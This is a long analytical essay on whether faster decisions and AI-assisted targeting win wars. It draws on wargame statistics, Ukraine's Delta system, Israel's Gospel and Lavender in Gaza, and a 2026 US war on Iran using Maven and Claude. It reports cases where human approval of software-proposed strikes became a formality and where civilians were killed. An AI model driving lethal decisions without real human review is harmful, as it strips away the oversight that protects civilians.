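Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of games needed. The totals are larger than the 190 or so battles needed to distinguish a 60 per cent win rate from a coin toss, because the researchers must estimate win rates both with and without the delay. They could leave out the undelayed games if they were certain that the two sides had equal chances, but teams and maps are rarely so well matched.

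Varying the length of the delay would also show roughly where speed stops mattering. A minute might ruin a missile defence but have no detectable effect on a brigade. In another version, Red's commander could use the ten minutes to check orders that software had drafted, some of them with errors. That would test the choice armed forces face, since human approval takes time but also catches mistakes. If Red won more often with the check than without it, the check would be worth the delay.

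The same method could show whether small advantages accumulate. If Blue wins 60 per cent of single fights and each fight starts afresh, it will win at least five fights out of nine about 73 per cent of the time. Researchers could then repeat the series with losses, ammunition and ground carried over from one fight to the next. A success rate well above 73 per cent would support Boyd's followers, while a lower rate would suggest that Red was using the campaign to recover and learn.

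### Why live exercises are too few

An American army training centre hosts about ten brigades a year. At one battle per brigade, 770 battles would take 77 years, and both the brigades and their enemies would change greatly in that time. Each brigade fights several battles during its stay, but these are not independent, because a unit that loses one battle may learn enough to win a later one. Weather and breakdowns also differ between battles. Because brigades go there to train, few commanders would want to spend their one visit as the slow side.

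A live unit would also soon notice the delay. A sensible commander whose orders arrived ten minutes late would let subordinates decide more for themselves. The trial would then partly measure how well the brigade adapts, which is useful to know but different from how much the delay itself harms performance.

Air combat is an exception. Mock fights between small groups of aircraft are short, and crews can fly several in a day. If the fights in the Link 16 trial averaged eight aircraft, its 12,000 sorties would amount to 1,500 fights. The Air Force could therefore test the effect of a delay of a few seconds with real pilots. The result would apply to engagements between aircraft, where few sceptics doubt that speed matters.

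Computer simulation is the practical alternative for ground campaigns. RAND (2006) estimated what networking alone adds to a force by simulating many individual units, each following its own rules. The researchers who reran the Battle of 73 Easting by computer could also have varied the speed of orders.

Games with human commanders and simulated troops would take longer but would still be feasible. Ten rooms running four two-hour games a day would finish 770 games in about twenty working days. The same officers would have to play repeatedly, so the researchers would need somewhat more games than the formula gives. They would also need several scenarios, because they would learn mostly about one river crossing if all 770 games were set there.

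AI players could remove the limit on the number of games. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports that an Air Force official expects AI to transform wargames in the coming years. But a thousand games between copies of one model would lack the variety of a thousand games between different commanders. If the model tends to attack too early, it will do so on both sides in every game, and a delay that prevents those early attacks may even look like an advantage.

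Simulations also contain only the friction that their programmers include. If trucks never break down and every unit obeys at once, deciding will take up a larger share of the cycle than it does in war, and the results will overstate the value of deciding quickly. Boyd's prediction that a slower force loses control of events is especially hard to test this way, because simulated soldiers panic only if the program includes a rule for it. A programmer who believes it will write a rule that makes confused units collapse, and the results will then match Boyd's prediction without testing it.

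Human players can become confused without a rule to simulate it, but they are not afraid of dying and have no voters or allies to persuade. A player who has lost half an army may surrender to save time, or fight on because the losses are not real. Researchers therefore cannot learn from wargames, however many they run, how long a real government and its soldiers would keep fighting.

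## Ukraine and Gaza: faster targeting in long wars

Unlike wargames, real wars show how long governments and soldiers will keep fighting. Observers can also see methods change as units receive new software or park their vehicles further from the front. Identifying what caused a result is much harder. In a single month an army may get new software, better drones, fewer recruits and worse weather, and nobody can rerun the month without the software to measure its effect.

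Both sides also choose what to publish. Ukrainian soldiers who fought in an autumn 2026 offensive, Operation Vivaldi, credit a new tactic that they refuse to describe, according to Meduza's *Why neither Russia nor Ukraine can turn the tide of the war* (2026). *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) repeats Russia's claim that its Lancet attack drones hit 77.7 per cent of their targets. Selective counting could produce such a number. If 400 of 1,000 drones hit, and their operators record every hit but only 115 of the 600 misses, a true hit rate of 40 per cent becomes 77.7 per cent. Both governments also have a diplomatic motive, since each wants to persuade Washington that it is winning, as Meduza's *Moscow and Kyiv enter winter locked in a fierce new battle* (2026) explains.

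### How Ukraine shortened the kill chain

In most armies, a report of a target goes up the chain of command before an order comes down. An intelligence section checks the report, a headquarters ranks it against others, and another cell picks a weapon. Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works*, an American observer's account of Ukrainian methods, points out that a target vehicle may drive away during any of these handoffs.

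Ukraine cut out many of them with Delta, a shared digital map that volunteers began building in 2014. It combines reports from drones and other sources, and soldiers can open it on a laptop or phone. An officer who clicks on an enemy howitzer sees when someone first spotted it and which units have already attacked it. A newer module, Target Hub, lists the friendly units able to hit it. Ukraine's 8th Corps compares this to a taxi service that sends the nearest car, according to Euromaidan Press' *8th Corps pioneers “Uber” for strikes* (2026). CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* also lists a similar program, Kropyva, which first became popular with artillery units. But in August 2025 Ukraine's defence minister ordered all levels of the armed forces to adopt Delta. Janes reports him saying that they use it to destroy more than 2,000 targets a day.

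The most useful before-and-after figures come from *Ukraine’s Most Potent Weapon*, which cites a battalion chief of staff in Ukraine's Khartiia Corps. He said that artillery once needed at least 20 minutes to fire its first rounds after a unit reported an enemy position, and now needs three to five. *What is the kill chain*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, gives a similar earlier time of 15 to 20 minutes or longer. Other officials describe far larger savings. Deputy defence minister Yurii Myronenko spoke of waits of up to 72 hours in an interview summarised by Briefly's *Ukraine's digital war tool cut the time between finding and striking*.

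| Who gave the figure | What it times | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khartiia Corps officer | From a unit's report to the first artillery rounds | At least 20 minutes | 3 to 5 minutes |
| 8th Corps | From writing a target report to a decision | Sometimes up to 3 days | Minutes |
| Myronenko | From detection to passing on data for a strike | As much as 72 hours | Minutes |

The three-day waits are worst cases, so they don't show that Delta made the whole army hundreds of times faster. Retellings also blur which interval is being measured. NV's *Ukraine cuts drone strike loop to 3–5 minutes*, citing The New York Times, applies the same minutes to the whole time from detection to strike, which would have to include the shell's flight. All the figures come from people with a reason to praise the system, and none comes with a sample of timed strikes.

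Even so, a cut from 20 minutes to about four would matter a great deal against targets that move. Suppose a mobile gun stays in one place for 15 minutes on average and may leave at any moment. The chance that it is still there after *t* minutes is e^(−*t*/15), which is 26 per cent after 20 minutes and 77 per cent after four. The same cut would make almost no difference against a trench that will still be there next month.

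Saving more time would also bring smaller gains. If removing human approval cut another minute, the chance of catching the gun would rise from 77 to 82 per cent. At their fastest, Russian gunners are already close to the physical limit. RUSI's *Russia’s Artillery War in Ukraine* found that they can complete a targeting cycle in three minutes when drones and radar work together, though others take 30 minutes. A shell needs 75 seconds to fly 25 kilometres.

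The 8th Corps saved most of its time by dropping the written report and the wait for a senior decision. People nearer the front now match weapons to targets. This change moved authority from senior people to junior ones, much as Boyd recommended, and did not require letting software decide what to hit.

### A front that hardly moves

By late 2026, both armies could strike within minutes, but neither could advance quickly. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group, estimated that Russia lost a net 27 square kilometres in October (Critical Threats, *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 1, 2026*, 2026). ISW put Russia's net gain in November at under 20 square kilometres, according to *Russia lost 68,000 soldiers in November to gain 20sq km of Ukraine* (2026), an Al Jazeera article reprinted by the Dominican Republic Post. Spread along a front of about 1,000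 kilometres, that gain is an average advance of less than 20 metres.

Other trackers disagree even about who gained. *ЗСУ вдалося відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій* (Kostenko, 2026) reported that Ukraine had won back 88 square kilometres in November and that Russia had ended the month with a net loss. *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn* (Jomini of the West, 2026) reported a sixth weekly Russian net loss in a row at the end of the month. Small groups of Russian infantry slip between Ukrainian positions, so the trackers may partly be disagreeing about which villages each side holds. All the estimates are tiny compared with Ukraine's area of some 600,000 square kilometres.

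The human losses are enormous, though again uncertain. Ukraine's General Staff counted 54,400 Russians killed or seriously wounded in October and 68,104 in November, each a record when announced. In RUSI's *Ukraine Straddles Diverging Fronts*, Jack Watling put Russian casualties at more than 35,000 a month and thought Russia was losing more people than it recruited. Ukraine publishes much less about its own losses, so outsiders cannot reliably calculate the ratio of Russian to Ukrainian losses.

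Operation Vivaldi, one of Ukraine's successes, shows that a campaign can be much slower than the strikes within it. Ukrainian commanders said they began preparing in May. Over the summer their forces choked off supplies to the Russian drone operators and electronic warfare crews north of Lyman, and in the autumn assault troops advanced. They gained 10 to 15 kilometres, which Meduza calls typical for this stage of the war.

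An American volunteer compared the preparation to snow building up before an avalanche. If he is right, quick strikes on supply lines accumulated into an operational gain, as Boyd's followers would expect. That gain still took months, and the amount of supplies the Russians lost probably mattered more than whether each strike took four minutes or eight.

### Two explanations for the stalemate

Sceptics can explain the slow front largely without reference to decision speed. Biddle's theory of force employment predicts that attackers who must hide and spread out will advance slowly against dug-in defenders. Russia's infiltration tactics fit this prediction well. Russia adopted them in place of mechanised attacks to save manpower, but a few soldiers who have crept into a village on foot cannot exploit a breakthrough. The Ukrainian analyst Konstantin Mashovets, quoted by Dominican Republic Post,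 says the method works only where Russia can keep up an almost continuous flow of infiltrators.

Ukraine's offensives support the sceptics. In September 2022 its troops retook most of the Kharkiv region in under two weeks, against thin Russian lines. In the summer of 2023, attacking through minefields and several lines of trenches, they needed almost three months to advance about ten kilometres to Robotyne. Ukraine had Delta both times, and its software was no worse in 2023, but the Russian defences were far deeper. However, this is only one pair of offensives, and Russia had also improved its drones and targeting between them.

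Ammunition matters too. Ukraine turned to cheap drones partly because it was running short of shells in late 2023, as Treston Wheat and David Kirichenko recount in Modern War Institute's *Innovation and Autonomy in Future War* (2026). In the same issue, Illya Sekirin, a drone pilot who has advised Ukraine's General Staff, thinks Ukraine could break through by massing its drone units on a narrow sector, then moving them to another once Russian reserves have halted the advance. In his view, institutional inertia has stopped it from trying. Nobody has tested his plan, but it would require generals to change how they deploy drones, and faster software would not make that change.

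Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025), in *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War*, go further and call targeting in Ukraine an adjunct to the war that is arguably more performative than decisive. That is hard to accept given the Ukrainian assessments, cited by Wheat and Kirichenko, that drones caused roughly 80 per cent of Russia's equipment losses by 2025. Even if the true share is half that, drone strikes have shaped how both armies move, hide and bring up supplies.

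Advocates of speed have a good reply to the sceptics. Russia and Ukraine both learned to strike quickly, so their advantages may cancel out, and a side that had stayed slow might have lost the war. A simple model shows why the front line cannot settle this. Let *v* be the rate at which one side advances, *a* the speed of its strikes and *b* the speed of the enemy's. Let *k* measure how much a difference in speed matters, and *x* stand for everything else, such as troops, shells and trenches:

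*v* = *k*(*a* − *b*) + *x*.

If *a* equals *b*, the first term is zero whatever the value of *k*. A stalemate then means that the other factors roughly balance, and it would look the same whether speed were worthless or the most important thing in war.

The model leaves out the possibility that speed helps defenders more than attackers. A defender can wait in a cellar, while an attacker has to cross open ground, where a drone may spot him and a shell may land four minutes later. If both sides strike faster, attacking becomes more dangerous for both and the front slows down. On this view, fast targeting is one cause of the stalemate. It is also one reason soldiers disperse and dig in, so the sceptics' and advocates' explanations overlap.

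Some evidence counts against the claim that a slower side would have lost. The 8th Corps says that before it had Target Hub, it sometimes waited three days for a decision, yet Ukraine did not collapse in those years. But many Ukrainian units may have had quicker ways to call for fire on urgent targets, and an army that can survive some slow decisions might not survive if all of them were slow. Ruzic reports that a Chinese military writer, Wang Ronghui, treats the time Western forces spend on human review as an opening to exploit. This slightly strengthens the official claim about rivals, though it is one theorist's doctrine as Ruzic interprets it. The war in Ukraine cannot test that claim, because Russia and Ukraine do not differ clearly in how much review they require.

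One side is faster than the other in some areas, and these differences could help show whether speed matters. Watling judges that Ukraine is ahead in strikes on the area behind the front, partly because it can control distant drones through Starshield, an American satellite network. Russia lacks Starlink, Starshield's civilian counterpart, and has struggled to hit moving vehicles far behind Ukrainian lines. Watling also reports American interference with Starshield's performance. If, after that interference, Ukraine lost ground in the sectors that depended most on Starshield but held elsewhere, the case for speed would be stronger. It would not be proof, because a drone that loses its link may be unable to attack at all, rather than attacking a few minutes late.

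### Israel's supply of targets in Gaza

Israel fought a far weaker enemy in Gaza, where speed mainly meant finding enough targets to bomb. In earlier rounds of fighting, its aircraft could destroy known targets faster than analysts could find new ones. Israel therefore built software to produce more, including the Gospel, which reviews intelligence and recommends targets. Adam Ropelewski, in the same Modern War Institute issue, cites an estimate that it does this "at least 50 times faster" than human analysts.

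The number of strikes rose by much less. Israel's military said that it had attacked about 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023, or nearly 430 a day. In its 51-day war in Gaza in 2014, it had attacked between 5,000 and 6,000, or roughly 100 to 120 a day. The daily rate rose only about fourfold because the numbers of aircraft, bombs and approvals did not grow 50-fold. Not all of this increase was due to the software, because the government was willing to bomb far more heavily after Hamas killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October.

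Six intelligence officers described a second system, Lavender, to the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, whose report appeared in +972 Magazine in April 2024. They said that it had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, about one in ten of them by mistake. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mostly to check that the target was male. Israel's military denied using AI to identify militants and said that analysts examined each target independently.

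If Abraham's sources are right, approval had become a formality, and software was in effect deciding whom to target without formal authority to do so. The haste is also hard to justify by military need. Twenty officers working ten hours a day could have spent ten minutes on each of the 37,000 names in about a month, and the war lasted two years. A militant's location may change within minutes, but officers can check his identity long before anyone finds him.

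### War aims and civilian deaths

Israel's main declared aims were to destroy Hamas's ability to fight and govern and to bring home the roughly 250 hostages that Hamas and its allies had taken. Israel killed most of Hamas's senior commanders and broke up much of its organized force. Yahya Sinwar, Hamas's leader in Gaza, died in October 2024 after an Israeli patrol came across him by chance, a year into one of the most intensive targeting campaigns in history.

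In June 2025, Barrett-Taylor and Wilde asked why data-driven targeting had not already made Hamas capitulate. That October, Hamas accepted a ceasefire and released the last living hostages, so military pressure may have achieved more than they implied. But the United States and several regional governments were also pressing Hamas to agree. Israeli troops had rescued only eight hostages alive, and most of the other surviving hostages came home through negotiated exchanges. When the ceasefire began, Hamas still had weapons and controlled part of Gaza.

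Part of the explanation is that Hamas could replace its losses. In January 2025 the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said that it had recruited almost as many militants as it had lost. If an army kills 1,000 fighters a month and the enemy recruits 900, the enemy shrinks by only 100. Finding the 1,000 faster does not reduce the recruiting. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde argue that targeting systems record that an enemy fights but not why. They compare such precision to that of a Swiss watch, which may keep time to a fraction of a second but still be useless if it is set three hours slow.

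By the ceasefire, Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 67,000 Palestinian deaths, without separating fighters from civilians. Israel said in January 2025 that it had killed about 20,000 fighters, when the ministry's total was about 47,000. Even by those figures, more than half of the dead were not fighters.

The number of civilian deaths depended on more than the speed of target generation. Abraham's sources said commanders had at times accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill one junior militant. In Goldfarb and Lindsay's terms, that was a judgment. The software multiplied its consequences, because four times as many strikes under the same rule will do about four times as much harm. Tunnels under crowded neighbourhoods and large bombs also raised the toll, and nobody has published data that separate these causes.

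### What the two wars can test

The wars in Ukraine and Gaza are both limited as evidence about targeting speed, for opposite reasons. Russia and Ukraine are too similar in speed for its effect to be visible at the front. Israel could find and strike targets far faster than Hamas could, but it also had an air force, tanks and vastly more explosives, so we cannot tell how much speed contributed to the destruction of Hamas's units.

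In Gaza, a large advantage in targeting speed, along with nearly every other material advantage, was clearly not enough to bring Israel a quick victory or the complete removal of Hamas. The war in Ukraine doesn't show whether fast targeting is necessary for victory, because neither army stayed slow throughout. It provides better evidence about single engagements, where cutting a wait from 20 minutes to four plainly helps a gunner catch a target before it leaves.

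Neither war gives separate evidence on decision speed in the strict sense. The Ukrainian figures cover reporting, checking and preparing the guns as well as the decision. In Gaza, the Gospel speeds up the supply of options, which comes before the decision.

Ukraine may already hold the data for a better test, because its units did not all receive Target Hub at once. Suppose the 8th Corps's strikes on moving vehicles rose by 40 per cent in the six months after it adopted Target Hub, while those of similar corps without it rose by 25 per cent. The 15-point difference would be a first estimate of Target Hub's effect, provided the corps had followed similar trends beforehand and faced similar enemies. Researchers could compare ground held and soldiers lost in the same way, to find out whether the advantage extends beyond individual strikes. They would need Delta's records of misses and delays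 as well as hits, and Ukraine has good reason to keep those records secret while the war continues.

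## The 2026 war with Iran

On 28 February 2026, seven weeks after Hegseth told commanders that speed wins, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. American forces had AI targeting software, command of the air and leaders who treated cycle time as a measure of success. Iran is a large state with many missiles and drones, but it could not find and strike targets nearly as fast. The war is the most direct test so far of the official case for speed, although the United States and Israel also had more wealth, better aircraft and the advantage of surprise.

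### From the first strikes to December

Accounts differ on when the fighting stopped because it has stopped and restarted several times. The main air campaign lasted 39 days. According to Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026), the opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases the same day. By 3 March an Iranian naval commander had claimed full control of the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage tankers use to leave the Persian Gulf. The United States and Iran agreed to a two-week ceasefire on 8 April, and Trump later extended it. When talks failed, the US Navy began blockading Iranian ports on 13 April.

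In mid-June the two governments signed an interim agreement to end the war. Tankers sailed through the strait again and the United States lifted its blockade on 18 June, as The Straits Times' *US-Iran deal takes effect, questions remain* (2026) reported. The agreement held for about three weeks. On 8 July, ABC News' *Is an Iran deal 'over' and war back on?* (2026) reported that both sides had launched new strikes and that Trump had suggested negotiations might be over. The United States then carried out a second round of strikes in retaliation for Iranian attacks on merchant ships, according to ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026). The blockade resumed on 14 July.

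In August, Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026) counted two diplomatic efforts that had paused the fighting without producing a lasting agreement. By early September, the two sides were trading attacks again. On 4 December, CBS News' *Live Updates* reported more attacks on tankers and an American strike on a drone that was laying mines in the Strait of Hormuz. It also reported that an Iranian official insisted Iran's seven conditions for reopening the strait were not negotiable. The war has shrunk since April but has not ended, so judgments from June, when the agreement looked like the outcome, should be read with caution.

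### What Maven did

American planners used the Maven Smart System, the platform that had let a team of 20 do the work of 2,000. Arquilla writes in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* that it is supposed to combine nine major kinds of sensor data, including video, radar and intercepted signals, with historical databases. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. The targets included air defences, command posts, missile and drone sites, ships and communications networks, according to Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran*.

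Maven also used Anthropic's language model, Claude. *The First AI War* (Slattery, 2026) relays reports from The Wall Street Journal and The Washington Post that the combined system suggested and ranked hundreds of targets while the Pentagon planned the attack. The system could also draft exit strategies and press releases. *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026) notes that Trump had told federal agencies and military contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic. These accounts do not separate Claude's work from the rest of Maven's, so it is unclear whether Claude picked out targets itself or mainly summarised what other software and analysts had found.

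Admiral Cooper, who commanded the campaign, insisted that people made the final decisions. It is harder to judge how much they relied on the software, because none of these accounts reports how often they rejected a target it proposed. Noah Sylvia, an AI specialist quoted in RUSI's *AI at war in Iran* (2026), said the faster tempo put commanders under greater pressure to create targets quickly. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* accepts that AI can speed up the kill chain but warns that analysts must still know when to question its recommendations.

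### Thirteen thousand targets

The attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 by the one-month mark, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Striking 13,000 targets in a month averages about 430 a day, or about 330 if it took the whole 39 days before the ceasefire. O'Connor describes the opening attack as joint but does not say how many of the first 1,000 targets Israel struck.

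The average of 430 almost exactly matches the rate at which Israel struck Gaza in the autumn of 2023. Matching it was impressive, because Iran is thousands of times larger than Gaza and aircraft had to fly much further for each strike. But the first day's total is a poor measure of decision speed. The United States had been massing forces in the region since January, and planners had weeks to choose the first targets. The number of aircraft and missiles ready probably limited the total more than the time needed to give an order.

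Arquilla says that the US Air Force's "Dragon" initiative aims to let AI hit 1,000 targets an hour. At that rate, the 13,000 targets would have lasted 13 hours. O'Connor cites the news site Axios, whose sources said that in July Cooper told the Pentagon and the White House that the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted". Running out of targets is not a new problem, and O'Connor compares Cooper's statement to remarks by Curtis LeMay during the Korean War and Donald Rumsfeld during the war in Afghanistan.

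Suppose planners know of 10,000 targets when a war begins and find 100 more each day. A force that strikes 430 a day will clear the list in about 30 days, and one that strikes 860 a day will clear it in about 13. After clearing the list, either force can strike only the 100 new targets that planners find each day. The faster force finishes about 17 days sooner, which matters if the enemy would have used the missiles or radars on the list during those days.

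When the attackers exhausted their target list, Iran probably still had targets of military value. A leaked American intelligence report concluded in May that the country still had about 70 per cent of its pre-war missiles and launchers. The attackers seem to have run out of targets they could find, much as Israel did in Lebanon in 2006.

### Aims and results

Trump said on the first day that the strikes were meant to change Iran's government. Within days he was demanding "unconditional surrender", as the Stimson Center recounts. He also wanted to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. Reopening the Strait of Hormuz later became another aim, although ships had used it freely before the war.

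| Aim or issue | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Iran's government | It survives under Khamenei's son Mojtaba |
| Surrender | Iran is demanding that the United States meet seven conditions |
| Nuclear programme | No lasting agreement |
| Iran's armed forces | Much of the traditional navy is gone, but missile and drone attacks continue |
| Strait of Hormuz | American escorts get many ships through, but traffic was about 65 per cent below normal in mid-November |

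The opening strike also comes close to testing Boyd's prediction that a faster attacker can make an enemy's organisation collapse. Iran lost its supreme leader and many senior officials in a single morning, but its forces hit back within hours and it had a new supreme leader within eight days. Small Wars Journal (2026) summarises an argument by Schmitt that Iran's decentralised leadership adapted quickly and that the strikes, despite their damage, had none of the intended strategic effects. Iranian units could fight without waiting for orders from Tehran. Boyd had recommended a similar arrangement to American officers, and here it helped the side with the slower kill chain survive.

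Breaking Defense's *Iran was the most successful failure in US airpower history* (2026), by the retired air force colonel Maximilian Bremer and Kelly Grieco, explains the result by distinguishing two air wars. The United States won a war of destruction high above Iran, but Iran won a war of disruption near the surface with drones that cost tens of thousands of dollars each. The danger to tankers was enough to make insurance for the passage collapse and strand hundreds of ships, so Iran did not have to sink every tanker.

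Iranian strikes also pushed American aircraft and carriers back to Israel, Jordan and the Arabian Sea. They could still bomb Iran from there, but they were too far away to guard a strait 21 miles wide. A drone launched 20 kilometres from a tanker and flying at 180 kilometres an hour would reach it in under seven minutes. A fighter coming from 600 kilometres away at 900 kilometres an hour would need forty. Even if headquarters issued the order in one minute instead of ten, the fighter would arrive more than half an hour too late. Bremer and Grieco want aircraft that can stay near the strait for hours, mobile air defences and large numbers of cheap interceptors. They do not think more intense bombing would have helped.

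The article dates from the weeks when the interim agreement was taking shape, and the Americans have since had more success in the strait. The US military says it has guided more than 4,000 commercial ships out through it in recent months, carrying 2 billion barrels of crude oil, according to CBS News. Iran can therefore no longer close the strait completely, but it can still make passage dangerous and expensive.

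The other American response was the blockade, which is very far from machine-speed war. Bremer and Grieco cite intelligence assessments that Iran could endure the first blockade for at least 90 to 120 days. The second had lasted 143 days by 4 December. Iran's currency had fallen to a record low, but its government had not dropped its conditions. Trump argues that the blockade is working well enough that the United States needs neither a deal nor more bombing. Either side may still give way, but how quickly strikes are approved will have very little effect on which one does.

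Ben Ari (2026) reported in *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* that by late August the war was draining American military stocks and political support. In September the Congressional Budget Office estimated that rebuilding the stock of defensive missiles would take five years. A high rate of strikes uses up an attacker's munitions sooner, but it does not explain the shortage of defensive missiles. American forces fired those to stop Iranian attacks, so their use depended mainly on how much Iran could launch.

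### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike hit Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor puts the dead at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Arquilla gives a total of 150, and Klare more than 170. Klare cites a New York Times report that an American investigation had found the United States responsible, but by late November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

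Press reports attribute the strike on the school to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. According to Arquilla, the targeting data predated the school, which opened about a decade ago next to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A person decided to strike, but nobody took the time to compare the old data with recent satellite images.

Without the findings, outsiders cannot tell whether Maven proposed the school as a target or an old list already contained it. Nor can they tell whether Claude had any part in it, who gave the warnings, or how long the officer who approved the strike spent on it. The right remedy depends on what went wrong. A more capable model might have noticed that a supposed military building had a playground, but only if somebody had given it a recent picture.

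If the reports are right, the error dated from years before the war, and a short delay before the strike would have helped only if someone had used it to look at new images. There had also been time to do that earlier, since the United States chose when to attack and had been preparing for weeks. Checking 1,000 targets for half an hour each takes 500 hours of work, which 50 analysts could finish in a ten-hour day.

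Speed may still have contributed indirectly. A headquarters that judges its staff by the number of targets they produce may never set aside that day for checking. But armed forces can neglect old records without hurrying or using AI, as the Americans did before they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Larry Lewis, who founded an AI centre at the Center for Naval Analyses and has advised the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often come from unchecked false assumptions. He said AI can speed up such errors if it simply copies existing procedures. He worries less about whether a person or a machine decides than about whether anyone checks the result afterwards, a step the task force in Anbar also tended to skip.

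### Three minutes per target

Arquilla blames the Minab school strike and similar strikes on the Air Force's "obsession with high operating tempo". He reports that air strikes also hit nearly two dozen other schools and 10 hospitals. He calculates that attackers hit about 500 targets a day in the opening weeks, which in theory left "just under three minutes" to consider each one.

The arithmetic is correct, since a day has 1,440 minutes and 1,440 divided by 500 is 2.9. But it assumes people review targets one at a time, around the clock. If *k* reviewers each work *h* hours a day and share *n* targets, each target gets 60*kh*/*n* minutes.

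| Reviewers | Hours each works per day | Time per target at 500 targets a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 2.9 minutes |
| 1 | 12 | 1.4 minutes |
| 20 | 12 | 29 minutes |
| 100 | 12 | 2 hours 24 minutes |

These times fall by two-thirds if every target needed three people's approval, and rise if analysts had examined many of the targets before the war. Arquilla's figure could be right, or even generous, if a single commander had to approve every strike. Without knowing how many people reviewed targets, we cannot treat the figure as an estimate of how carefully they reviewed them.

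The list of schools and hospitals does not prove his point about tempo either. If one target in 400 is a mistake, a force that strikes 13,000 targets will make about 32 mistakes, whether it takes a month or a year. Haste is to blame only if it raised the rate of mistakes. That is reasonable to suspect, because tired people in a hurry check less, but nobody has published the rate for this campaign or for a comparable slower one.

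Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, makes a broader criticism. In May he warned in *The Unintended Consequences of Iran's Asymmetric Strategy and America's AI War* (Feldstein 2026) that the war would test the limits of protecting civilians. In November he told O'Connor that leaders "have conflated speed/scale with military victory" and that the war had not borne out their theory. He said targeting systems produce as many good military targets as possible but do not address whether striking more of them faster leads to strategic success.

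Feldstein is surely right that a count of targets is a bad measure of progress. The US Air Force used a similar measure in Laos when it counted trucks. It is harder to know what American leaders believed. They may have expected speed to win the war, or they may have expected Khamenei's death to bring down the government and had no good plan in case it didn't. Bremer and Grieco's account fits the second explanation better, because they say the United States had no serious plan for the war of disruption. Faster software does not cause that kind of mistake, but it may help to hide it by producing impressive numbers every day.

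### Whether a slower campaign would have done better

Defenders of speed can reply that bombing alone was never likely to meet these aims. *The Air Power Illusion* argues that no regime in modern history has fallen solely because an enemy bombed it. Arquilla himself thinks that few strategic bombing campaigns have achieved victory on their own, and he had already argued in April that AI could not make such campaigns succeed (*In Iran, air power fails America once again*, Arquilla 2026). He does see good uses for military AI in supporting troops, supplying bases and predicting when aircraft will need repairs.

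If bombing rarely topples governments, its failure to do so in Iran is weak evidence about whether speed matters. Suppose one theory holds that bombing has a 2 per cent chance of toppling a government at any speed, and another that a fast campaign raises the chance to 6 per cent. A fast campaign would fail 98 per cent of the time under the first theory and 94 per cent under the second. Someone who thought the two theories equally likely before the war should now lower the probability of the second only from 50 to 49 per cent.

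However, if even a threefold improvement leaves the chance of success at 6 per cent, the choice of aims and methods mattered far more than the pace, as the sceptics say. Hegseth and Cooper also promised more than a slightly better chance. In March Cooper said that AI was helping American leaders to make smarter decisions "faster than the enemy can react", but Iran did react, disrupting shipping for nine months.

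Even so, speed may have saved American lives. If an enemy can fire 100 missiles on the first day and attackers destroy a tenth of its surviving launchers each day, it will fire about 1,000 missiles before it runs out of launchers. If they destroy a fifth each day, it will fire about 500. Iran did not shoot down an American fighter over its territory until 3 April, five weeks into the war, which suggests the early strikes on its air defences worked.

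But those strikes also benefited from surprise and stealth, and the evidence on missiles is less favourable. If Iran still had 70 per cent of its launchers after 39 days, the attackers had destroyed on average less than 1 per cent of the remaining launchers per day, unless Iran was repairing or replacing many of those it lost. Even the fastest American response did not stop attacks like the Iranian drone strike that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait on the second day of the war.

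Nobody can compare the campaign with a slower version of itself. The strikes on Iran in June 2025 are a poor comparison because they were much shorter and had narrower aims. So is Kosovo, where NATO wanted Serbia to withdraw from one province and was not trying to replace its government. A slower campaign against Iran might have failed in the same way, with more American deaths. It might also have hit fewer schools, or given negotiators time to reach an agreement before both sides had lost so much.

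The war therefore adds to the evidence from Gaza that fast targeting is not enough to win, even for a side that controls the air. The evidence from Iran is stronger because American leaders had put such faith in speed beforehand. However, the war cannot show how much speed contributed, or whether a slower force would have done worse.

The war is more informative about delegated authority. People approved strikes quickly enough for the attackers to hit 1,000 targets in a day and 13,000 in a month, and at Minab someone probably approved one too quickly. By July commanders were short of targets rather than time to approve them. Letting Maven order strikes on fixed targets without human approval would mainly have used up the targets sooner. The argument for wider authority is stronger when a launcher appears for a few minutes or a drone is already flying towards a ship, but those cases were a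 small part of what Maven was for.

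## Engagements that speed decides, and the authority they require

A missile flying just above the sea at 300 metres a second may come over a warship's horizon 25 kilometres away, which gives the crew 83 seconds to respond. Most sceptics of the machine-speed premise accept letting software fire by itself in such cases. The US Navy has allowed this since 1980, when it installed the first Phalanx gun on the carrier USS *Coral Sea*. According to the US Navy's *MK 15* (2021), Phalanx can search for a missile, evaluate whether it is a threat, track it, fire and check the result without help.

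Other defences use the same idea over longer distances. With Aegis, the navy's larger ship-defence system, a captain can choose how much to leave to the software. In the most automated mode, it fires at anything that meets conditions the captain has set. Israel's Iron Dome estimates where each rocket will land and doesn't fire at those heading for open ground.

### A seventy-second intercept

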